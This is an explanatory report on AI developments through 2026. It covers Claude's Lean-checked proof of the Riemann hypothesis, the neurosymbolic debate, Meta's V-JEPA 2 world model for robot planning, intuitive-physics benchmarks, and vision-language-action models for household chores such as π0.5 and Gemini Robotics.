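On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes finding a simpler setting where two quite different ideas worked together, then guiding Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

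The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. They also confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement that Mathlib already listed as the Riemann hypothesis. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

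Without Lean, mathematicians might have taken years to accept a proof of this length. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, other people soon shortened the code to 300,000 lines and then, with great effort, to 76,000. Alpöge acknowledged that he did not yet understand all of the argument.

The accounts of Alpöge's work describe Lean as the final check. They don't establish whether its error messages also helped Claude find the argument, or whether Anthropic used Lean to train Claude.

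| Case | Symbolic program in the search | In training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Derived every fact | Created the examples | Its derivation was the proof |
| AlphaProof | Carried out every step | Supplied the reward | Checked the proof |
| Gold-medal models, 2025 | None | Unknown | None |
| October manuscripts | None reported | Unknown | Checked fewer than half |
| Unique Games Conjecture | None reported | Unknown | Checked the proof |
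| Riemann hypothesis | None reported | Unknown | Checked the proof |

### Checking the right statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but someone still has to check that it is the intended statement. A Lean proof can be valid while the accompanying text describes something else, just as a network can get every digit sum right while misreading the digits.

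In the Navier–Stokes case, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs.

The physicist and blogger Peter Woit made a more serious objection to the Yang–Mills announcement. OpenAI had described its result as part of the official prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official description excludes this weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties. He objects to how OpenAI described the theorem, and no proof checker could have detected that mismatch. The Riemann proof was safer in this respect because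 Mathlib's definition existed before the proof.

### Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI

Gary Marcus had argued for years that neural networks needed symbolic parts, and the results of DeepMind's two systems at the 2024 Olympiad gave him a strong example, which he cited in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). His *AlphaGeometry2* also notes that the core of AlphaGeometry is a kind of symbolic prover that researchers have been building since the late 1950s. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, which Marcus wrote with Vaishak Belle, argues that AI needs more than scale and that large neural models still struggle to reason reliably with symbols.

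The argument fits the 2024 systems well. AlphaGeometry can't derive anything without its engine, and Lean checks every step of an AlphaProof proof. The later results are harder to classify. In a 2026 interview published by Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus said that AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods, in products such as Claude Code, while saying publicly that scaling would be enough.

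One reply is that using a symbolic tool is different from having symbols built into the architecture. A language model that writes Lean code is still a general neural network, and it can use the same abilities to write a letter or a web page. For example, De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated a widely used file-compression program into Lean and proved it correct for every possible input.

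The disagreement is partly about what "neurosymbolic" means. Marcus told Scientific American that neurosymbolic AI covers "a very large universe" of designs. If the term includes any neural network that can run a program, then nearly every leading system of 2026 is neurosymbolic, and the claim that AGI will be neurosymbolic is almost certainly true but too broad to help researchers decide what to build. The narrower claim, that developers must design symbolic reasoning into the system, is more useful, but it looks weaker after 2025 and conflicts with Sutton's argument for general methods.

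Marcus still has a reasonable point about training. If a model learned to reason because programs marked millions of its answers, those programs contributed to its ability, even if it now works without them. But a student who learned arithmetic from an answer book doesn't need the book afterwards, and system design is concerned with what the finished reasoner must contain.

### Experiments that could settle it

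The simplest experiment would give the same model the same open problems with and without access to Lean and other code. If the model found nearly as many proofs without these tools, they would mainly be useful for checking. The 2025 medals and the order of work on OpenAI's later results suggest that it would find nearly as many, at least for some kinds of problem.

A developer could also train two copies of a model, using symbolic checkers to reward one and only the judgement of people or language models to reward the other. If the second copy never learned to write long, correct proofs, symbolic checking would be necessary in training. Only a few companies could afford this experiment at a useful scale, and none has published such an experiment.

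A purely neural reasoner could be reliable over long proofs if it was good at checking itself. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. The probability that a 1,000-step proof is correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model rereads its work and catches 99% of its errors, the probability rises to about 99%. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's model spent much of its effort on verification.

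More than half of the main results in the October release have no Lean proof, and mathematicians could use them to test whether errors become much more common as arguments get longer. Experts have not yet examined most of the manuscripts, so three withdrawals do not yet show that the error rate is low. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American he expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors.

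If a purpose-built system solved problems that general models with Lean could not, using a similar amount of computation, that would be good evidence for building symbols in. The main results of 2026 are evidence against it, since general models now do the work that DeepMind built AlphaProof to do.

### Tasks without an automatic judge

Automatic checking can reward millions of attempts during training with little effort, and it makes a low success rate acceptable in use. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, so most attempts presumably failed. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical constructions by writing code. Kyu-Hwan Lee of the University of Connecticut told Dong-A Ilbo that even if eight in ten of its attempts are wrong, the other two can lead to new research. A doctor whose advice was wrong eight times in ten would be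 dangerous, because patients have no quick way to identify the good advice.

Most human work has no equivalent of a proof checker. No program can decide whether a manager handled a complaint fairly, and the effects of a lesson or a treatment may take months to appear. Physics is close to mathematics but still depends on experiments, as the head of the research company Physical Superintelligence pointed out after an employee used Claude to prove a conjecture about quantum computing (UA.News, *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*).

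Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting or its explanation is clear. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, read thirty of the October manuscripts in his field and found only seven noteworthy, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

However, computers can check a wide and growing range of tasks. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. The compression program shows one way the range can grow. Programmers used to test such software on a selection of inputs, which could miss a rare error, whereas a proof covers every input. But someone has to state precisely what the software should do, and nobody can state precisely what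 it takes to comfort a friend or run a good meeting.

Physical tasks are harder to learn by trial and error. It is often easy to tell whether a robot has picked up a cup, but each attempt takes several seconds, wears down the motors and may break the cup. Lean can check thousands of proof steps in that time, and a wrong step damages nothing.

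## Planning robot movements with a learned world model

Yann LeCun has long argued that human-level AI needs a world model, and that a machine could learn most of it by watching. The clearest test of this claim is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and others at Meta released in June 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then used it to control robot arms.

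### Learning by filling in gaps

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design LeCun proposed in 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input inside a network. Training on a video clip goes like this:

1. A program cuts the clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
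3. A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the embeddings of the hidden blocks, not their pixels.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

The error is:

*L* = ‖*P*(*Δ*, *E*(*x*)) − *E′*(*y*)‖₁

Here *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, *x* is the visible part of the clip, *y* is the whole clip and *Δ* marks the hidden positions. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the predictor gives 0.2 and 0.5 where the right values are 0.3 and 0.1, the error is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

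The networks could learn to give every block the same embedding, which would make their predictions perfect but useless. To prevent this, the target embeddings come from *E′*, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's own. Gradient descent does not adjust the copy directly.

Predicting embeddings lets the system ignore unpredictable detail. When a ball rolls across a lawn, its path is predictable but the exact position of each blade of grass is not, and a system that predicts pixels has to guess both. The benefit comes from ignoring such detail rather than from predicting fewer numbers, since each frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, while its embeddings contain 360,448 numbers.

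The trained encoder was good at recognising movement. It also helped to predict what people in kitchen videos would do one second later. Averaged over types of action, the right action was among the top five predictions 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an earlier system eight times as large.

### Adding the effects of actions

A system trained only on videos may predict that a cup will fall, but it cannot predict what would happen if a particular robot arm moved 5 cm to the left. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated remotely. Seven numbers describe the arm in each frame: three for the position of its gripper, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. Given the current frame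 and an action, the predictor forecasts the embeddings of the frame a quarter of a second later.

The videos had no rewards or labels for the task. They included failures, which are useful here because a fumbled grasp still shows what happens when the gripper closes in the wrong place.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then chooses the actions *a₁* to *a_T* that minimise:

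‖*P*(*a₁*, …, *a_T*; *s*, *z*) − *z_goal*‖₁

*P* is now the new predictor, *s* is the state of the arm, and *z* and *z_goal* are the embeddings of the current image and the goal image. The planner picks the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In the timed experiments it looked only one action ahead, and each cycle worked as follows:

1. The camera takes a picture, and the encoder turns it into embeddings.
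2. The planner draws 800 possible moves at random, none longer than about 13 cm.
3. The predictor forecasts the result of each move, and the planner measures how far each forecast is from the goal.
4. The planner draws 800 more moves, centred on the best ones so far. It goes through ten rounds of this.
5. The arm makes the move on which the search has settled, and the cycle starts again with a new picture.

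Frequent replanning makes up for inaccurate predictions. In one example, the correct move was about 10 cm along one axis, but the predictor rated a move of about 5 cm as best. A robot arm that made the shorter move would stop halfway, take another picture and plan the rest of the movement from there.

### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, without training it further on the robots there. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory. For comparison, they tested Octo, a robot model trained mainly by imitation.

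| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Octo was first trained on more than a million recorded robot movements, while V-JEPA 2-AC used only about 23,000. This supports the idea that training on ordinary video can replace much of the training on robot data. But the two systems also differ in design and in how they choose actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video. The robot also succeeded at placing the box far more often than at grasping it, which is odd because grasping is the simpler task. The extra goal images in the placing task may have helped.

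The other rival was Cosmos, which predicts future images by generating video. In the one laboratory where both systems ran, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many moves, making each prediction about 150 times faster. A pick-and-place task took up to 18 actions, so planning one could take more than an hour with Cosmos, compared with under five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. But Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so a team that specialised in video generation might have got better results.

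The tasks were short, and people did part of the planning by giving the robot pictures of intermediate steps. For pick-and-place, the first picture showed the gripper holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination and the third showed the final result. The robot worked towards the first for four actions, the second for ten and the third for four. Without the intermediate pictures, a planner that looks one step ahead can easily get stuck. For example, if the goal picture shows the cup and gripper on the right, but the cup is still on the left, a gripper already on the right has to move away from its goal position to fetch the cup.

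Planning further ahead is hard for two reasons. Errors accumulate when the predictor works from its own predictions, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Trying 800 moves for one step is manageable, but trying every combination over two steps means testing 640,000 plans. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

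### Possible and impossible videos

Psychologists study what babies know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as a ball passing through a wall, and measuring whether they look longer. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar test for AI, built from 1,416 simulated videos. It covers four principles: objects still exist when hidden, keep their form, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other.

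The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change course, and otherwise it should roll on. Two videos show these outcomes, and the other two swap them, so that the ball goes through the brick or changes course when no brick is there. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by learning which movements look strange.

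Researchers ask multimodal language models whether a video is plausible. For predictive systems such as V-JEPA 2, they measure the prediction error, which they call surprise, and check whether it is higher for the impossible video. Guessing would score 50%. On the main set, people scored 96.4%, V-JEPA 2 57.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6% and GPT-4o 53.8%. The models' scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of several runs.

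The first V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test but only 53.8% on IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The earlier score was evidence of a skill that worked in the original test's simple scenes but didn't carry over to more natural ones.

Later systems had made little progress by late 2026. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 56.3% for a new video world model, slightly below V-JEPA 2. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which scored between 48% and 50% when asked directly. Giving them relevant notes on physics from other videos raised the best score to about 54%.

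One reason for these scores is that language models tend to label every video as possible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, found that one model was right about 93% of the possible videos and 7% of the impossible ones. After they trained it on matched pairs of videos, it was right about 45% and 57%, respectively. Overall accuracy rose by less than one point, to 51.1%, so the model answered "impossible" more often but was hardly better at telling the two kinds apart. In another example, GPT-4o was shown dominoes falling without the ball touching them, and it explained the fall by a transfer of energy that had not happened.

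None of these language models was among the leading ones of late 2026, so a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra could do much better. Researchers could check this on Meta's *Leaderboard*, which scores results on 344 videos whose answers are private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them.

### What surprise measures

Prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed V-JEPA 2 a falling ball above either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap, but in both settings the average error was higher when the ball stopped. The error seemed to depend on how the ball moved, whether or not the movement was physically possible.

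Hristov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's embeddings. It identified impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58% of the time, while the same method applied to a network trained to reconstruct pixels did no better than chance. The embeddings therefore contain a little physical information that a pixel-based network lacks, and the prediction error is a poor way to extract it.

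*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) tested whether the model's surprise occurs at the place and time of the impossible event. The study used a smaller V-JEPA trained on videos from cameras worn on young children's heads. For 150 pairs of videos, it compared the average prediction error over the whole scene with the error at the event itself. The two measures led to different verdicts on 43 pairs. In 19 of those, the whole-scene average gave the right verdict but the error at the event gave the wrong one, so the model got credit for reacting to something else.

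These findings make V-JEPA 2's success with robots look narrower, but they don't contradict it. The planner only has to predict what the scene will look like a moment after a small movement, usually with the object in view. IntPhys 2 requires a system to keep track of a hidden object and what it could have done while hidden. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) questions whether watching is enough to learn this. Babies also push, drop and chew things, while V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained without any such interaction.

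### LeCun's argument and AMI Labs

LeCun accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code. His case against relying on them starts from the difference between text and sensory data. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are perhaps 100,000. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most differences between frames are noise. LeCun concludes that a machine has to learn which parts of the world are predictable and forecast those. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he also objects that language models have no lasting memory of what they experience.

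After leaving Meta in November 2025, LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to build world models. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Michael Rabbat, who helped develop V-JEPA 2, leads its work on world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product to release within months. The company hopes to eventually build a "universal world model" and has named manufacturing, robotics and biomedicine as early uses.

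AMI Labs has publicly defended its approach more than it has shown results. At a conference in July, LeCun again called language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The same month, his colleague Pascale Fung argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over systems that generate video, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story from September, names AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy in the field. V-JEPA 2 therefore remains better public evidence for LeCun's claim than anything from his company.

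### Can generated video do the same job?

Other companies think a system that can generate realistic video of what happens next will have learned how the world works. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans in 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world". But realistic video doesn't prove that a system has learned how the world works. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Physics-IQ to separate physical accuracy from visual quality. In one video that Shang and colleagues generated with an existing model, a tennis ball hits a rubber duck and the duck doesn't move.

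PhiZero, by Shang and colleagues, combines the two approaches. The system first describes how a scene will change, using 256 symbols for about four seconds of video, and a video generator then draws the result. Adding the description step raised the generator's score on a revised version of Physics-IQ from 21.2 to 41.2, which is higher than the scores of much larger systems.

The result supports half of LeCun's argument, since forecasting changes in an abstract form worked better than predicting pixels directly. But PhiZero makes those forecasts with an adapted vision-language model, which predicts one symbol at a time from a vocabulary of 25,000, much as it would predict words. Continuous, noisy video may therefore be less of an obstacle to language models than LeCun suggests, if another network first turns it into suitable symbols.

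### World models inside language models

A language model might also form a world model without anyone designing one, because knowing how the world works helps to predict text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found structured information about space and time inside language models and called it evidence of "literal world models". In *muddles about models*, Marcus accepts the data but replies that a pattern correlated with geography is not a causal model of it.

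Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know the true state of the board. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes two requirements. A model should allow the same continuations after different sequences of moves that lead to the same Othello position, and it should be able to distinguish sequences that lead to different positions. Good play is not a reliable sign of a good world model, since networks trained on random moves formed more accurate world models than those trained on strategic play. This may be because random play covers more of the possible positions.

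Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, concludes that there is no strong evidence yet that language models form abstract world models. Networks trained only on Othello, chess or mazes provide some evidence, but their abilities may come from "bags of heuristics", which are large collections of separate rules of thumb that work in most cases. A model that predicts legal moves might have hundreds of such rules without representing the board as a whole.

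Mitchell also objects that nobody has defined "world model" rigorously, which affects LeCun as much as his opponents. Marcus, who also thinks AI needs world models, says in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that he is not clear how LeCun defines the term. LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money, which may make the problem worse.

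Mitchell suggests asking which questions a world model should be able to answer, and how easily. V-JEPA 2 can quickly estimate what a camera will see after a gripper moves 5 cm, but it can't reliably determine whether a ball hidden behind a wall still exists. The rules GPT-6 Astra wrote down for ARC-AGI-3 games were also a world model, in explicit form, but they described only small worlds without noise. A household robot would need to predict the effects of its movements and keep track of hidden objects in the same kitchen.

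## Robots doing housework in unfamiliar homes

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was difficult or impossible to reproduce. The usual explanation is that animals evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still feels like work.

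Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that AI researchers should start with sensing and acting and let intelligence grow out of them. He also argued that a robot can often look at the world instead of storing a description of it. Other researchers' robots typically made a detailed internal description of a room and reasoned about it before moving. Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviours that responded directly to the sensors. One layer might steer away from obstacles, another might make the robot wander, and a third might send it towards distant places. In 2002 iRobot, a company he had co-founded, released the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which can clean floors in homes it has never been in but can't pick up a sock in its way.

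For most newer household robots, developers reverse Brooks's order, starting with a network trained on text and pictures from the web and teaching it to move last.

### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model begins as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. Developers train it further on recordings of robots, usually made while a person operates the robot remotely. The model receives pictures from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink". It then produces a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and receives new pictures and joint positions once the robot has carried out some or all of it.

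π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, produces commands in chunks of 50. The robot follows 50 commands a second, so the model has to produce a new chunk at least once a second. Each command has 18 or 19 numbers, which control two arms, their grippers, a lift and a wheeled base.

One way to produce a chunk is to turn movements into tokens and predict them one after another, like words. Training is fast, but generating the tokens in sequence is slow for a robot that is already moving. The alternative, flow matching, starts with random numbers and gradually turns all of them into a chunk together. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, give a training objective that, for a single random draw, is:

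*L* = ‖*v*(*tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*, *t*, *o*) − (*ε* − *a*)‖²

Here *a* is the action chunk the human operator performed, *ε* is random noise, *t* is the share of noise in the mixture, and *o* is the robot's observations and task. The network *v* must predict the difference between the noise and the operator's action chunk from the mixture.

Suppose an action is a single number. The operator's value was 0.3 and the random value is 0.7. At *t* = 0.5 the network receives 0.5 and should output 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. To produce a movement later, the program starts at a random value, say 0.7, and takes ten steps, subtracting a tenth of the network's output each time. If the outputs are right, the value goes to 0.66, then 0.62, and ends at 0.3.

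Starting from noise also helps when there are several good ways to move. If some operators reached around a glass on the left and others on the right, a network trained to give one best guess might average the two routes and hit the glass. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to either route.

π0.5 uses both methods. It learns from action tokens first, and then its developers add a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces movements by flow matching. Before each movement, the main model writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert works from that.

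### Three homes the robot had never seen

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. Other examples came from robot arms fixed in place, which are easier to carry into homes, and from various robots in laboratories. The web supplied captioned images, questions about images and the locations of objects in them. In the second stage, the researchers added examples of experts talking a robot through chores one subtask at a time.

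Black and colleagues then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer and put clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. The scores gave partial credit. With four dishes to move, a robot got one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four but placed none in the sink would score 50%. The researchers report that the robots succeeded consistently in each home, on tasks that mostly took two to five minutes.

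The training data included the same chores in other homes, so the tests showed that the robots could transfer familiar skills to new rooms and objects. This is easier than working out an unfamiliar chore.

To test how much the variety of homes mattered, Black and colleagues trained versions of their model with wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave each version the same number of distinct examples, so the versions with more locations didn't have more data. Performance on four chores in mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Both depended on the other sources of data, since versions trained only on wheeled-robot data did much worse.

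The web data made no clear difference to how well the robots did the chores overall, but it helped them pick out unfamiliar kinds of objects, such as funnels and pill bottles. Knowledge from pictures and text apparently carried over to the robots' choice of object.

But knowledge about objects was not enough to plan a robot's actions. When GPT-4 rather than π0.5 chose the subtasks, the robot did worse than with any other method tested. The robot did slightly better with π0.5 choosing subtasks than with a human expert choosing them, possibly because π0.5 had learned which commands it could carry out.

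The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and spills that their own arms hid from the cameras. They sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. Black and colleagues suggest that more memory would help with tasks that involve several rooms or require remembering where things are.

### New skills in 2026

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. The company's *π0.7* (April 2026) describes a model that can also recombine skills. The company had collected no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and when the robot was asked to do it, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. After several such sessions, the developers trained a planner on the instructions, and the robot then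 did the task much more reliably by itself.

The company searched π0.7's training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related recordings from a public collection. These looked quite different from what the robot eventually did, so π0.7 had not simply replayed a recording.

The laundry result is probably better evidence of transfer. π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no examples of those arms doing laundry. Its success rate matched that of expert human operators who had an average of 375 hours of remote-control experience but were trying the task on those arms for the first time. The model also matched specialised versions at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, so general training no longer seems to reduce performance, at least on these tasks.

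Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July, can control a whole humanoid robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes it walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it on a low shelf. The company's own success rates, as reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, vary widely:

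| Task for the humanoid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick something up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that DeepMind had trained the model on every task in its demonstration video. The video is therefore little evidence of how the robot would handle a chore it was not trained on.

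Version 2.5 followed in November. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task. An improvement of that size would raise the success rate for tying a rubbish bag to between 57% and 88%. In Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoids using the model sorted loose car parts into trays with a 96% success rate, but a production line is much more predictable than a stranger's kitchen. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks.

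### A hundred simulated chores

Companies choose the tasks they show, so an outside test is useful. Stanford University's BEHAVIOR Challenge puts a wheeled, two-armed robot in simulated houses. The 2025 challenge had 50 chores, which took 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The 2026 challenge had 100. Entrants receive 200 demonstrations of each chore, so the challenge mainly tests how well robots do long tasks, and to a lesser extent unfamiliar ones.

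BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by a score called Q, which gives partial credit for the goals a robot achieves. If a chore requires three plates in a cupboard and a closed door, a robot that puts away the plates but leaves the door open scores 0.75. The share of attempts in which the robot finishes everything is much lower:

| System | Q | Chores finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, 50 chores | 0.261 | 11.2% |
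| Larchenko and colleagues, with GPT-6 Astra on some chores | 0.446 | 27.3% |
| Shanghai system, before adding recovery | 0.604 | 40.6% |
| Shanghai system, with recovery | 0.641 | 45.4% |

The last three systems attempted the 100 chores of 2026. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the Shanghai system, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics built. Its scores come from the public version of the test, so they are not an official ranking.

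Larchenko's team won in 2025 and concluded that its model, based on π0.5, needed more training. In 2026 the team trained it for longer and made several smaller changes, and its Q on the original 50 chores rose from 0.260 to 0.371. The organisers had reduced the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. The team still fell to ninth place. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the runner-up used a world-action model, which combines choosing actions with predicting how the scene will change.

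For 14 chores, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their robot model with GPT-6 Astra, a language model. Astra observed the scene and moved the robot through software tools, and it began each attempt with a record of its earlier practice. Astra averaged 0.639 and the robot model 0.108. The team had picked chores on which Astra did better in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage. Astra's result is still a large change from 2025, when GPT-4 was the worst planner Black and colleagues tried.

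### Twenty steps in a row

Long chores are hard partly because small failure rates compound. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete a 20-step chore about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real chores involve many more decisions. In *Foresight* (2026), successful runs of four BEHAVIOR chores took an average of 427 calls to the robot's model. If one call in a hundred caused a failure that the robot couldn't undo, it would finish only about 1% of such runs, compared with 65% if one call in a thousand did.

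Recovering from failures changes these figures a great deal. If the robot in the 20-step example can correct a fraction *r* of its failures, its chance of completing each step is 0.95 + 0.05*r*. It then finishes the chore about 42% of the time when *r* = 0.14 and about 94% of the time when *r* = 0.94.

Those values of *r* come from one part of the Shanghai team's experiments, in which a real robot made pour-over coffee. When the robot failed at a step that involved handling the paper filter, simply trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials. Adding a network that took account of the failed attempt raised this to 94. At a second step, the same network raised the figure from 8 to 82.

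Trying again often fails because the first attempt has changed the situation. If one edge of a filter's support ring slips below the rim of the cup, pushing down again may wedge it there. The robot has to lift the ring, line it up and lower it again instead. In the full Shanghai system, a vision-language model compares the robot's recent actions with what the cameras show, and other programs check details such as whether an object is in the gripper. The system turns the resulting advice into numbers that adjust the next movement.

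Across the full set of simulated chores, this kind of correction raised the completion rate by only about five percentage points, so the coffee figures can't be typical of every failure. Some failures, such as dropping an egg, allow no second attempt.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) reports a larger improvement with a system that supervised several retrained robot models. On five BEHAVIOR chores, the system finished 37% of attempts, compared with 7% for π0.5 alone. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the supervision and how much from the changes to the robot models.

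### Data, touch, speed and simulation

Language models could learn from text already online. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, a founder of Physical Intelligence said that the web has no comparable supply of robot actions, so the company has to create its own. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations total about 1,950 hours, whereas V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, learned from more than a million hours of video.

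Developers are finding ways to use other data. Physical Intelligence labels recordings with the speed and quality of the work, so that π0.7 can learn from clumsy attempts without treating them as examples to copy. Robots in use also produce data. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave, whose robots fold laundry, to an earlier model's pretraining, people had to intervene half as many times per load, though they still had to intervene.

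Simulation is another source of training data. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon turns camera recordings of a real scene into thousands of simulated practice attempts. But simulators only approximate friction, cloth and liquids. The Shanghai team's robot model succeeded 94% of the time on short simulated tasks and 58% of the time on 12 real tabletop tasks, though differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. On the same real tasks, π0.5 succeeded 27% of the time.

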